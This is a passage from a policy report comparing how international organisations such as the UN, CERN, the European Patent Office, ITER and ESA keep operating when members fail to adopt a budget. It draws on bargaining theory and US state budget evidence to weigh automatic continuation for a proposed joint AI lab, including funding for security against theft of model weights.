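The United States may be close to the limit. Its 22% share of the 2025 and 2026 regular budgets is about $1.6 billion, and its share of two years of peacekeeping, which costs roughly $5.5 billion a year in total, is about $2.9 billion. On this rough estimate, it would lose its vote if it owed around $4.5 billion. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September, and would have been over the limit without the $827 million it paid that month for the regular budget and peacekeeping. The UN's own calculation may differ by a few hundred million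 dollars.

The sources do not show whether Article 19 influenced the payment. Either way, a state can stay nearly two years behind indefinitely and keep its vote. It also keeps any seat it has on the Security Council, and a permanent member such as the United States keeps its veto.

Two years would be far too long for a lab because it is half the useful life of its chips. A six-month limit would at least take effect while the unpaid money could still make a difference.

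### Cuts and the 2027 budget

In 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by $577 million (15%) and abolishing 2,681 posts, according to the United Nations. The Assembly adopted a budget about $270 million (7%) below the previous year's. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026) reports that the UN cut about 2,900 posts on 1 January. By October the reduction had reached 3,116 posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026).

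Withholding cash seems to have given the United States more influence than the spending cap did in 2006. The American delegate welcomed the smaller 2026 budget and a proposed cut to peacekeeping, but said "incremental change is not enough" (United Nations' *Resuming Session ‘Under Considerable Strain’ of Ongoing UN Liquidity Crisis* (2026)). It is hard to say how many of the cuts would have happened anyway, because Guterres also presented them as a way to make the UN more efficient.

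However, a smaller budget does not solve the problem of members not paying. If the lab in the example cuts its budget from €100 million to €93 million, the members who pay will send €72.5 million instead of €78 million, and the lab will still be 22% short of its budget.

For 2027 Guterres has proposed a core budget of $3.302 billion and 11,150 posts, $40.8 million less than the comparable budget for 2026. Major building projects in Nairobi and Geneva bring the total to $3.408 billion (Babs-Kufeji, 2026, *Jimoh Ibrahim-led UN Committee Considers $3.3bn Budget*). The Assembly has until 31 December to adopt it. Guterres told the Fifth Committee in October that efficiency could not make up for "an unstable financial foundation".

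### What a default rule needs behind it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a separate body in The Hague, is a closer parallel to a lab that has to control something dangerous. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its agreed $91 million budget, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). As of October the United States still owed €13.6 million of its €17 million contribution, and the OPCW had already spent its entire €8 million reserve. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would pause operations in December, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons.

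The OPCW already had permission to do this work, so automatic continuation would not have kept the inspectors in Syria. A lab's default rule should therefore come with a duty on members to keep paying, like the one in the EU's supplementary research programmes and in the treaties of some patent and science organisations. The rule should also let the director draw on a reserve without a vote, and list the bills to pay first if the money still runs short. Without such a list, a director who had only half the expected cash during a dispute would have to choose between paying for electricity and paying the guards, and the members who had not paid could object to the choice.

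## How patent and science organisations write the rule into their founding texts

Article 47 of the European Patent Convention lets the President of the European Patent Office keep spending, and obliges the member states to keep paying, if the year begins without an adopted budget. About 40 states belong to the convention, which created the office in Munich, and their representatives adopt its budget in an Administrative Council. CERN and other science organisations have rules of their own, but they rely more on funding arrangements that make a missed budget unlikely.

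### Article 47 of the European Patent Convention

The article is one of the convention's financial provisions, which appear in the European Patent Office's *Chapter V*. Its spending rule resembles the EU's provisional twelfths. Each month the President may spend, under each heading, "up to one-twelfth of the budget appropriations for the preceding accounting period", but no more than one twelfth of the draft budget.

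The Council can authorise more spending if it respects the other provisions of the same paragraph. One of those provisions caps spending at the draft budget, so on a literal reading the Council can exceed last year's level but not the draft. Suppose a lab with this rule had a budget of €120 million last year. If the draft is €150 million, the limit is €10 million a month and the members can raise it to €12.5 million. If the draft is €90 million, the limit is €7.5 million a month and the members cannot raise it without adopting a budget. A lab's founders should probably let the members exceed the draft in an emergency.

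Most of the patent office's income comes from fees. Applicants pay the office directly, and the states pass on part of the renewal fees they collect from patent owners. During a deadlock the states keep making these payments under the previous year's conditions. If that is not enough, they "shall pay each month, on a provisional basis" whatever extra contributions the office needs to use its spending authority, including any increase the Council has allowed. The convention already contains the formula for dividing these contributions, and a state that pays late owes interest.

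What the states owe therefore rises and falls with what the office may spend, without a vote on the amount. The OSCE's Regulation 3.04 lacks this link, because it lets the organisation spend a full year's budget but bill the states for only half a year's. A joint lab would depend much more on the states' duty to pay than the patent office does, because it would have few customers in its first years.

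Article 47 mentions only "expenditures", not commitments. A lab that copied it would also need to say whether the director may sign a three-year contract during a budget deadlock.

### The Unified Patent Court and the Sava Commission

The Unified Patent Court has heard disputes over European patents since 2023. The states that created it copied the spending rules in Article 47 but not the rules on contributions. Article 31, in the European Patent Office's *Statute of the unified patent court*, gives the court the same monthly twelfths and the same lower-of-two limit, and lets its Budget Committee authorise more. Any duty on the states to pay would have to come from another part of the court's agreement, so a director could not tell from Article 31 alone whether to send out bills during a deadlock.

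The International Sava River Basin Commission, through which four states manage a river in the western Balkans, has the shortest rule that covers both contributions and spending. Its budget is due 30 days before the financial year begins on 1 April. If the members miss that date, the Financial Rules of the Sava Commission (2010) authorise its Secretary to "collect contributions and incur expenditure" up to the amounts in the current year's budget until the members adopt a new one.

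The rule takes effect when the members miss the deadline, so the Secretary has a month to send out bills before the old budget ends. The rule sets no monthly limit, so the Secretary could spend a chapter's whole annual amount in April. That matters little in a small secretariat, but it would worry the members of a lab that can spend a year's computing budget on one training run.

The Sava rules also require a reserve of at least 15% of the commission's general fund, or about 55 days of spending. The Secretary can use this minimum for basic running costs and only has to inform the members. If one member owed a quarter of the budget and paid nothing, a 15% reserve would cover the gap for about seven months. The Secretary can also move up to 20% of a chapter's money to another chapter with the chairman's written approval, whereas the OSCE needed all 57 states to agree to similar transfers.

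A rule like this can be useless if the board has to authorize the spending. The Regional School of Public Administration (ReSPA) trains civil servants in the western Balkans. Under the Financial Regulations of ReSPA (2010), the Governing Board "may authorize" spending of one twelfth a month if it has not adopted a budget. The formula looks like Article 47, but the board that failed to agree on a budget has to agree on the twelfths too. The director must also send out bills within seven days of the budget's adoption, and the regulations do not mention bills before then.

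### CERN and ITER

CERN's founding states signed its *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention* in 1953 without a rule for late budgets. But the protocol required the Council, where the member states meet, to make provisional arrangements for the opening period, until the end of 1954, and an annex fixed what each state would contribute. EFAI's founders could make similar arrangements for 2027.

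The protocol also let the Council adopt Financial Rules by a two-thirds majority, and CERN's late-budget rule is there. In the version that CERN (2017) adopted, the Director-General may do three things until the Council adopts a budget:

- spend on operations, each quarter, a quarter of the previous year's operating expenses;
- make commitments for multi-year projects that the Council has already approved, up to the cost of completing them;
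- spend what is necessary for "the preservation of CERN's assets" and to meet its legal obligations.

CERN's rule suits a laboratory better than a flat twelfth because construction spending follows the building schedule. Suppose a lab spent €70 million on operations last year and €50 million on a datacentre that will cost another €200 million to finish. Monthly twelfths would limit it to €120 million this year. Under CERN's rule it could spend €70 million on operations and, if the contracts called for it, sign €90 million of new contracts for the datacentre. New projects would need a separate vote.

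The permission to preserve assets has no spending limit. In an AI lab it would clearly cover cooling and guards, and arguably the protection of model weights, but it would be hard to apply to most safety research.

CERN also bills its members during a deadlock. They owe half of the previous year's budget by 10 February and, if there is still no new budget, another 30% by 10 June. The rest is due when the Council adopts a budget. If CERN spent at last year's rate, this 80% would last until the middle of October. Short-term bank loans or credit lines can cover gaps, such as the weeks before 10 February. The penalty for late payment is weak. Interest applies only to what a state still owes on 31 December, so a state could leave the February bill unpaid for more than ten months without being charged interest. CERN's *Resources planning and controlling* (2024) dates the latest revision of the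 Financial Rules to June 2024, so the current wording may differ from the rules described here.

ITER's negotiators included a late-budget rule in the draft financial regulations of April 2006, which are annexed to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the conclusion, by the Commission* (2006). The rule uses the EU's formula for new commitments but does not cap them at the amount in the draft budget, so by December the limit would be almost 17% above the previous year's total. The ITER Council later approved its regulations, possibly with changes.

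ITER has no separate limit on payments. It pays its bills "as they fall due", whether they come from the new commitments or from earlier years. This protects suppliers and ITER's reputation with them, while the limit on commitments controls the total.

The members must advance contributions to cover these payments, but only "in conformity with the financial regulations of their respective Designated Agencies". This condition could make the duty ineffective when it is most needed. If the agency that pays for the United States had no appropriation during a shutdown, its own rules would forbid the payment. A lab's founders may have to accept such a condition from some governments, which should then pay part of their share in advance.

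### Organisations without a known rule

Three European science organisations have no published rule as clear as CERN's. The founding treaty of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) in Heidelberg, the *Agreement establishing the European Molecular Biology Laboratory* (2012), contains no such rule. It requires the Director-General to submit a budget by 1 October and the EMBL Council to adopt it, and leaves the rest to Financial Regulations.

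The convention of the European Space Agency (ESA) requires the agency's Financial Regulations to provide for "any interim measures required in the event of non-approval of budgets". It does not describe those measures, so governments that ratified it agreed to have a default rule without agreeing on how much it would let ESA spend.

We found no late-budget rule for the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile. Its convention, published by the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs as *ITS No. 15 of 2018*, leaves financial arrangements to a separate protocol.

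### The clauses compared

| Organisation | Reference amount | Cap | Who can allow more | Do contributions continue? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Patent Office | Previous year's budget | One twelfth a month, or one twelfth of the draft if lower | Administrative Council, up to the draft | Yes, monthly, as needed | None |
| Unified Patent Court | Previous year's budget | One twelfth a month, or one twelfth of the draft if lower | Budget Committee, up to the draft | Not in this article | None |
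| Sava Commission | Budget of the year that is ending | Full yearly amount of each chapter | No special procedure | Yes, at the same level | None |
| ReSPA | Previous year's core budget | One twelfth a month, if the board votes for it | No special procedure | Not covered | None |
| CERN (2017 rules) | Previous year's operating expenses | One quarter each quarter, plus approved projects, asset protection and legal obligations | Council, for new projects | Yes, up to 80% of the previous budget | None |
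| ITER (2006 draft) | Previous year's commitments | One quarter, plus one twelfth for each month past | No special procedure | Yes, within members' own financial rules | None |
| EMBL | No rule in its agreement | – | – | – | – |
| ESA | Left to its Financial Regulations | – | – | – | – |
| ESO | No rule found | – | – | – | – |

All six rules base the amount on a particular year, whereas the OSCE used the last adopted budget, so the rules could break down in a second year of deadlock. None of them adjusts the amount for inflation. The drafters probably expected a delay of a few weeks.

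The rules also differ in how easily members can change them. Article 47 is in a treaty, so a government cannot simply vote to remove it during a dispute, but correcting a mistake in it is slow. CERN's Council can amend the Financial Rules with the votes of two thirds of the member states, and did so in 2017. That majority can fix a bad formula, but it could also weaken the rule during a deadlock. A lab could put the permission to continue and the duty to pay in its treaty, and leave the percentages and dates to financial rules that a large majority can amend.

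### Ceilings that last for several years

Science organisations try to settle the total amount years in advance, so the yearly budget mostly has to divide money that the members have already accepted in principle.

EMBL's member states decide unanimously on a spending ceiling for several years and on a minimum period of membership. They then adopt each annual budget by a two-thirds majority, and a state that dislikes a budget may not leave before the minimum period ends. EMBL's agreement does not cover what happens if a ceiling expires before the members have set the next one. In the EU, Article 312(4) keeps the old ceilings in force in that situation.

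ESA reduces the same risk by renewing its ceiling early. Its members unanimously set a level of resources for five years, then towards the end of the third year set a new level for the five years starting with the fourth. If they agreed on a level for 2026–2030, they would have to set the level for 2029–2033 by the end of 2028. If those talks failed, the old level would still cover 2029 and 2030, giving them two more years to agree. A joint lab could adopt this at no cost, although it would have to predict its computing needs further ahead than anyone can predict them well.

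Inflation can reduce what a fixed ceiling buys, as it did with the OSCE's frozen budget. The founders of ESA's predecessor, the European Space Research Organisation, limited it to 306 million accounting units over its first eight years, according to the *Financial protocol of the European Space Research Organization* (2012). They set the limit at the prices of June 1962, when they signed the protocol, so later price rises did not reduce what it could buy. Raising the limit required a unanimous vote.

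Every year, CERN's Director-General draws up a five-year plan that includes the next year's budget. The Council adopts the budget in June, or in September at the latest, which leaves at least three months for a late agreement. It later adjusts the figures for changes in costs, and little is left to dispute by December. The 2018 adjustment of 0.27% raised the member states' contributions from 1,119.9 to 1,122.9 million Swiss francs, according to *Final 2018 Budget* (Steinacher, 2017), which presented the final budget to the Council for information only.

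### Votes that one member cannot block

Under the majority rules of these organisations, no single state can veto the annual budget. ESA and ESO each need the approval of two thirds of all their member states. At EMBL, two thirds of the states voting must be in favour, and those in favour must either provide two thirds of the contributions or include every voting state except one.

Under EMBL's rule, in a lab where A pays 50%, B 30% and C 20%, B and C could pass the budget against A, because only one state would be opposed. In a lab with ten members, A would need one ally to block the budget, and the two together would have to pay more than a third of it. The rule therefore protects large payers from being outvoted as a group without giving any one of them a veto. In the three-member lab, B and C would still need A's money, and A might be slow to send it.

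ITER's members decide most questions by weighted vote, apparently including the annual budget. During construction the EU's side has three votes and each of the other six parties has one, and a decision needs six of the nine. No party can block a decision alone, since even if the EU's side votes against, the other six parties have the six votes needed. In the operating phase there are 20 votes, and a decision needs 11 from at least four members. The United States has three votes, so it could not block a budget alone, though it could under the Forethought draft for a joint AI lab.

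Votes can also depend on payment. Under the European Space Agency convention, a state loses its vote once its arrears exceed one year's contributions, unless two thirds of the members think the cause is beyond its control. At EMBL and the UN, the threshold is two years' contributions. Under ESA's convention, a state without a vote is also not counted when a decision must be unanimous. A member that has lost its vote over arrears therefore cannot veto the next five-year ceiling, and a joint lab that keeps unanimity for large decisions should copy ESA's clause.

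### Programmes that members choose to join

ESA also avoids disputes by letting members stay out of projects they do not want. All members must pay for the science programme, basic activities and fixed common costs. Other programmes, such as most rockets and satellites, are optional. After the ESA Council accepts an optional programme, a state has three months to declare that it is not interested. The rest sign a declaration that sets out the phases, the expected cost, each state's share and the amount of the first binding commitment. Only the participants vote on that programme's budget.

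A state that opposes a rocket programme therefore has no reason to hold up the whole budget, and it has no vote to block the programme itself. Through its annual budgets, ESA mainly collects money that states have already promised. A state that leaves must still pay its share of contracts that ESA signed under approved budgets. States last subscribed to a new round of optional programmes in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, according to the European Space Agency's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025).

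A joint lab could run large training projects this way, with every member still paying for shared costs such as guards and electricity. Letting members opt out would be harder for a frontier model than for a satellite, because a state that stayed out would still face the risks if the model were stolen or behaved dangerously, and would want a say.

ITER's members agreed in 2006 to provide more than 80% of the construction resources in kind, as components and seconded staff, and divided the components into about 90 packages. A missed budget at ITER's headquarters therefore directly affects less than a fifth of the construction resources. But the members depend on one another's parts, and each national parliament can delay the machine by cutting the money for its country's parts. *Nuclear fusion project faces delay over US budget cuts* (AFP, 2017) reports that ITER's head, Bernard Bigot, travelled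 to Washington in December 2017 and warned that American budget cuts could delay completion. Automatic continuation of ITER's own budget could not have replaced the American components.

### Two disputes over multi-year money

In early 2004 the European Molecular Biology Conference, an intergovernmental body that funds fellowships and courses, had to call an extraordinary session over its budget for the following years. Its agreement, in a text from the Parliament of Montenegro, requires unanimity for the multi-year maximum. The states settled on an increase of 33% over six years, or about 4.9% a year if spread evenly. Earlier proposals were for a larger increase, to pay for new parts of a nine-year plan and strengthen the fellowships, according to EMBO (2004), the organisation that runs the programmes. Because every state had to consent, the final figure was probably closer to what the most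 reluctant ones would accept.

ESA carries out much of the work for the EU's €13 billion space programme. The agreement that governs this work and its funding had to be renewed for 2021–2027, but talks with the European Commission had "been stuck for a while", said Josef Aschbacher, who became head of ESA on 1 March 2021. At a meeting on 17 and 18 March, ESA's 22 member states voted to extend the previous agreement to keep the programmes on track (Research Professional News, *Agency countries vote to extend previous agreement to keep programmes on track*). The two sides signed the new agreement in June.

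The extension kept the work going on the old terms for the months the negotiators needed, but it required a vote. ESA's members had little reason to refuse, since most also belong to the EU and wanted the satellites. Members of a joint AI lab could have much more to gain from refusing, especially if they disagreed about whether the lab should train its next model.

Long commitments can also fail because a project costs more than planned. ITER's members capped the construction budget in 2010, and the ITER Organization's *2012 ITER Financial Statements* reported the cap unchanged two years later. ITER has since revised its plans, which now need an estimated €4.2 billion more from the EU side. Science Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER* reports a warning from the EU's auditors that Euratom, the EU's nuclear programme, may be unable to sustain such contributions. A multi-year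 ceiling settles the yearly budget only while the cost estimate behind it is right, and estimates for AI computing are likely to go wrong sooner than those for a fusion reactor.

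## Whether automatic funding prolongs deadlock

The main objection to automatic continuation is that if funding continues anyway, nobody has to agree on a budget. Senate Democrats made this argument against the Lankford–Hassan bill, and the OSCE's four years on an old budget seem to support it. Good theory and some statistical evidence, mostly from US states, also support the objection, but stopping funding by default has a poor record too.

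### How the default affects the deal

The fallback outcome is what happens if negotiators do not agree. It affects the deal they reach even if it never takes effect, because each side rejects any offer it likes less than the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, developed this idea into a theory and applied it to local referendums on public budgets. One official proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fixed amount applies instead. The worse that amount is for the voters, the more the official can ask for and still win.

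Suppose two governments own a lab whose old budget was €100 million. Government A wants €150 million and government B wants €60 million. Each prefers a budget as close as possible to the amount it wants, and both must agree to a new budget. One government makes a single proposal, and the other accepts or rejects it.

B wants a budget of €60 million, so if the default is zero, a closure would leave it €60 million short. B will therefore accept any budget up to €120 million, which is no further from what it wants. A can get €120 million if it makes the proposal, while B can get its €60 million if it does, because A prefers a small lab to none.

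If the default is €100 million, B rejects anything higher and A rejects anything lower, so the budget stays at €100 million. If the default falls to €50 million, it is only €10 million less than B wants, so B will accept no more than €70 million.

| Default | Budget if A proposes | Budget if B proposes |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | €120 million | €60 million |
| €50 million | €70 million | €60 million |
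| €60 million | €60 million | €60 million |
| €100 million | €100 million | €100 million |
| €160 million | €150 million | €140 million |

If the default *d* is below B's wish *b*, B will accept at most 2*b* − *d*. If the default lies between the two sides' wishes, it stays in force.

No default in the table is neutral. Lowering it from €100 million to €50 million cuts the final budget by €30–40 million, whoever makes the proposal, so a default that shrinks over time favours the member who wants less. B can get cuts by waiting, without having to win an argument for them. At the inflation rate the OSCE experienced, even a fixed default of €100 million would fall in real value to B's preferred €60 million after about eight and a half years.

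The budget freezes only if one member wants more than the default and another wants less. If computing costs rise so much that A wants €250 million and B wants €120 million, both want more than the €100 million default, and they will settle on €140 million if A proposes or €120 million if B does. A lab whose members all want to grow would probably not stay at last year's level for long. A freeze is more likely after a safety scare, when some members want to speed up and others want to stop.

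The proposal may also come from someone other than A or B, such as the lab's director. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) considers an official who wants the largest budget the voters will pass, and a director could be in the same position. An ambitious director could get €120 million from these two members if the default is zero, but no more than €100 million if that is the default. Automatic continuation therefore gives cautious payers some protection against the staff as well as against each other.

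### When each budget becomes the next default

Under automatic continuation, members who agree a budget also set the default for the following year. In *Mandatory Versus Discretionary Spending*, Bowen, Chen and Eraslan (2014) modelled this with two parties that repeatedly divide a fixed sum between a public good and payments that benefit only one party. They compared a system in which spending on the public good lapses unless the parties renew it with one in which it continues until they change it.

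They found that continuation leads to more spending on the public good. It also leaves both parties better off, judged before the bargaining starts, if they care enough about the future, power changes hands often and their views are not too far apart. The condition about power makes sense because a party that may soon lose control has reason to want spending that its opponent cannot simply let lapse.

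A joint lab might not meet these conditions. Power would change hands often enough if the members took turns drafting the budget. But in the Forethought draft treaty the United States would keep its majority, so it would have less to gain from protecting spending against a future majority. Members that disagree about whether to train the next model may also be too far apart for everyone to benefit.

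*Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a model in which the value each party places on the public good changes over time. In this model, rules that always continue spending or always end it are usually inefficient. More flexible rules can be efficient, such as programmes that expire on a set date or amounts that depend on circumstances. A lab could, for example, tie its default security budget to the number of models it stores and how dangerous they are.

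### Why a cheaper deadlock may last longer

Real negotiators can refuse an offer and come back the following week, so *Late Budgets* (Andersen, Lassen and Nielsen, 2010) treats a late budget as a war of attrition. In the model, each week of delay hurts both sides by angering voters and taking up the politicians' time. When one side can no longer bear this, it concedes and the other gets the budget it wants.

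In a simple textbook model of deadlock, winning is worth *V* to each of two governments, and each week of deadlock costs each of them *c*. In equilibrium, each government has a chance of about *c*/*V* of giving in during any week, and the deadlock lasts *V*/(2*c*) weeks on average. If *V* is €20 million and *c* is €1 million, the average is 10 weeks. If automatic continuation halves the weekly cost to each government, the average rises to 20 weeks.

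In both cases each government expects to lose €10 million in total, but the lab's losses can differ greatly. If the rule doubles the length of the deadlock but cuts the weekly damage to the lab by 90%, the lab suffers a fifth as much damage overall. If the rule cuts the weekly damage by only a third, the lab ends up worse off than without the rule. A drafter should therefore focus less on whether continuation lengthens deadlock than on how much harm each extra month does. That harm can also grow, as it did at the OSCE.

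### What the records of US states show

US states are useful for testing this because they pass similar budgets under different default rules. Andersen and colleagues collected the dates of budgets in 48 states from 1988 to 2007, using news reports and a survey of state budget officers. They found that 23% were late, by 31 days on average and by almost six months at worst.

They then compared states while allowing for the economy, party control and other differences. Governors signed budgets two to three weeks earlier in states where a delay would close non-essential services than in states where it could not. By comparison, divided government, in which different parties control the governor's office and the legislature, or the legislature's two chambers, delayed budgets by about two weeks.

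Default rules rarely change, so this estimate comes from comparing states and does not show what happens when a state changes its rule. Andersen and colleagues advise caution because many states that expect a shutdown have never had a late budget, and can threaten one at little risk. *Preventing Government Shutdowns* (Louk and Gamage, 2015) cites a survey suggesting that officials in 11 states did not know what a late budget would mean.

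Lassen, in *Lessons from state governments about the government shutdown*, reports that states with softer rules have late budgets more often and take longer to finish them. But he thinks it more likely that states whose budgets are often late for other reasons, such as polarised politics, eventually pass laws that make lateness less painful.

Klarner, Phillips and Muckler (2012) found the same pattern. They argued that politicians have more reason to compromise when failure would hurt them badly, both politically and personally, and their tests on late state budgets supported this. Patricia Kirkland and Justin Phillips tried to test cause and effect more directly, using state budgets from 1968 to 2010, about 19% of which were late (Kirkland, *Are Divided Governments the Cause of Delays and Shutdowns?*, Niskanen Center, 2019).

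Kirkland and Phillips simulated the elections to find states where a small shift in votes would have switched the result between divided government and one-party control. The result in these states was close to random, so those with divided government should otherwise be similar to those under one-party control. Divided government made late budgets more likely, but it made no difference in states where a late budget closes the government.

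This is the best evidence that a threat of closure helps opponents agree, but chance decided only who won the elections, not which states had shutdown rules. States with those rules may differ in other ways that help them finish their budgets on time.

Andersen and colleagues also found that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment delayed the budget by about a week. They attribute the delay to negotiators using the old budget as a reference point, which makes agreement harder when conditions have changed since it was passed. A joint AI lab should expect much the same difficulty, since its computing costs could change far more in a year than a state's revenue usually does.

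The study found no sign that requiring more than a simple majority delayed budgets. Few states have such a requirement, so this is only mild reassurance for a lab that wants one.

Researchers have done much less of this work outside the United States. The political scientist Robert Putnam used the promptness of regional budgets in Italy as one of 12 measures of how well regional governments performed, but he did not test default rules.

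### Three states with automatic continuation

Wisconsin and Rhode Island both keep the previous budget in force when a new one is late. Wisconsin is often late. Its longest delay, in 1971, lasted until 4 November, about four months into the financial year, and its 2007 delay lasted until 27 October. Rhode Island has had its rule since 1935, but when Louk and Gamage were writing, it had missed the deadline only in 1992 and 1993, by about two weeks each time. Budget officials in both states said that the rule had not removed the pressure to agree.

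Louk and Gamage conclude that fears of endless deadlock are probably exaggerated, though they admit that two states are not much evidence. The difference between the two states suggests that a state's politics matter more than its default rule.

North Carolina is a harder case for supporters of automatic continuation. Until 2017 its legislature had to pass stopgap bills when the budget was late, but a 2016 law replaced these with an automatic rule. According to the UNC School of Government's *What Happens If North Carolina's State Budget Is Not Enacted*, agencies may keep spending at the level of the previous year's recurring funds. The rule freezes pay and leaves out most one-time items, which avoids paying again for a finished building.

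North Carolina's budget was due in summer 2025 but did not arrive until July 2026. Republicans controlled both chambers, but their leaders could not agree, and the state kept spending at levels largely set in 2023. In March 2026, WHQR reported in *North Carolina still doesn't have a budget* (2026) that no new deadline would force an agreement.

Axios' *North Carolina budget impasse strains Medicaid, schools, prisons, even the zoo* (2026) reports that the zoo could not hire enough people to open its finished Asia exhibits. Phil Berger, the state Senate leader, said the situation was better than a shutdown.

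The delay of about a year was roughly twice as long as the longest in the 1988–2007 data. North Carolina was already among the states that passed their budgets latest in that period, long before it had the rule, which fits Lassen's suspicion that late states adopt soft rules. The rule may also have prolonged the deadlock, since it made delay less disruptive and a much longer delay followed. Politics may have become more bitter since 2007 too, so the longer delay can't be attributed to the rule alone.

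The freeze did create some pressure. The final deal included a range of pay increases and tax cuts (Michels, 2026, *NC budget agreement finally reached*). Governor Josh Stein, a Democrat, objected to several of its tax and policy measures but signed it because it raised pay for teachers and police (Michels, 2026, *Gov. Stein signs NC budget as a compromise measure with legislators*).

A joint lab should not copy North Carolina's limit on filling vacant posts. Once both chambers have passed their own versions of the budget, agencies may not fill a vacant post that either version would cut. In Walker's *Continuing Budget Authority for FY 2025-26*, the state budget director also included posts that a proposed compromise text would eliminate. The rule limits hiring that lawmakers may soon reverse, but it lets one side freeze a vacant post by proposing to abolish it. In a lab, a member that disliked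 safety testing could use such a rule to stop the lab from replacing testers who left.

### Whether a painful default works better

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, argues that Congress needs new "penalty defaults" to push it towards deals that reduce the deficit. These are fallbacks that lawmakers design to be worse for every side than a compromise.

The American record is mixed. A 1985 law set targets for the federal deficit and ordered automatic cuts across many programmes if Congress missed them. The cuts took $11.7 billion from the 1986 budget. When Congress was on course to miss the 1988 target by $20 billion, its leaders and the President reached a deal to avoid another round of cuts. Louk and Gamage think the threat of cuts helped produce the deal.

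Congress tried again in 2011. It asked a bipartisan committee to find $1.2 trillion in savings, with automatic cuts to defence and domestic programmes if the committee failed. It failed, and the cuts began in early 2013. Republicans could tell their supporters that they had cut spending, and some Democrats were pleased to see the military lose money. In terms of the lab example, the penalty was between what the two sides wanted.

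Fowler (2016), in *PAYGO for Punctuality*, studied a related threat, the automatic cuts that pay-as-you-go laws impose if Congress does not offset new spending or tax cuts. He analysed the dates of federal spending bills from 1994 to 2014 and found that Congress finished sooner under the 1990 law but later under the 2010 law. On average, it passed its last spending bill on 25 November under the first law and on 21 February under the second.

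A complete stop in funding is the most painful default, and it did not prevent the three US lapses of 2025–26. Some of the states that nearly always finish their budgets on time may do so because they fear a shutdown, but if that threat failed to produce a budget for a lab, the lab would shut down. For a lab that stores dangerous models, a small chance of leaving the weights unguarded may well be worse than a large chance of a budget three weeks late.

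### Who bears the cost of delay

A shutdown puts much of the pressure on people who have no vote on the budget. In 1991 Maine sent 10,000 state workers home without pay, and its budget still came 18 days late. In 2009 California gave contractors and taxpayers IOUs instead of money. *Intergovernmental Costs of Political Gridlock* (2019) examines how late state budgets can also leave towns and counties waiting for transfers.

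These costs can still influence politicians when the people who bear them vote. *Irresponsible Parties, Responsible Voters?* presents evidence that American voters hold state legislators responsible for late budgets. A joint lab's owners would be national governments, and few people would base their vote on the lab's budget. A threat to close the lab would therefore put less pressure on its owners than a shutdown puts on a state legislature. Shutdown rules seem to save two to three weeks in the states, but they may save less for a lab.

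Louk and Gamage would rather put any extra pressure on the negotiators themselves. Several states have tried this:

- California stops legislators' pay if they miss the budget deadline.
- Washington State has made it a misdemeanour since 1959 to pass a budget late, but has never enforced the law, although its legislature has been late three times.
- West Virginia extends the legislative session when the budget is late and lets members consider nothing else.
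- Illinois raises the majority needed from one half to three fifths after 1 June, to reward an early deal.

Most of these would need changing for a lab, because the delegates on its board are paid by their governments, which could make up any pay the lab withheld. The West Virginia rule would transfer more easily. A board without a budget could lose the right to approve new training runs, partnerships or members until it agreed one.

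The Illinois rule seems unsuited to an organisation in which one member may want to block everything. A lab could instead lower the voting threshold over time, for example from four fifths of the votes to two thirds after three months of deadlock. A member that wanted a smaller budget would then have a reason to settle before it lost its veto. But the outvoted governments might still refuse to pay.

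### Keeping some pressure on

The most practical reply to the objection is to protect essential work and freeze everything new. The guards would stay and the safety tests would continue, but the lab could not start larger projects until its members agreed. Lassen warns that funding the most popular or important programmes removes some of the pressure to agree and prolongs the talks. The choice is still reasonable if stopping the protected work would do serious harm.

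However, a freeze on new projects puts more pressure on some members than on others. In the lab example, A wants to expand the lab and would lose a great deal from a freeze. B wants a smaller lab and might welcome one, especially if its real aim is to prevent the next training run. To give B a reason to negotiate, the rule also has to suspend something B values, such as new contracts for its companies or its researchers' access to spare computing time.

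Louk and Gamage suggest another way to reduce the advantage that a default gives to one side. Each time lawmakers pass a budget, they could also pass a default budget for the following year. If a joint lab did the same, its members would set the fallback while they could still agree, and it would never be more than a year out of date when a deadlock began. They would have to negotiate two budgets at once, but each member would know less than usual about whether it would want to block the next budget.

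## Which parts of a joint AI lab should keep their funding

For a lab to protect its essential work during a deadlock and freeze the rest, its founders have to decide what counts as essential. Few governments would object to paying guards, but many would object to paying for the next training run. Safety work is harder to classify, because the people and chips that make a model safer can often make it more capable too.

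### Security staff

A lab cannot undo a theft of its model weights, because the thief keeps a copy. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Financial Times, adds that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the developer applies to the public version. A month without security could therefore do permanent damage, unlike a month's delay to a new building.

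The threat also continues while the members argue. In early December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both were at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a company at level three can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November. That is dozens of times EFAI's initial funding. A new joint lab would probably start with weaker defences than these companies, and hostile governments would know that it held several states'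 secrets in one place.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. Because no theft of this kind is yet known, the case for automatic funding depends on how bad a theft would be and how exposed the companies are.

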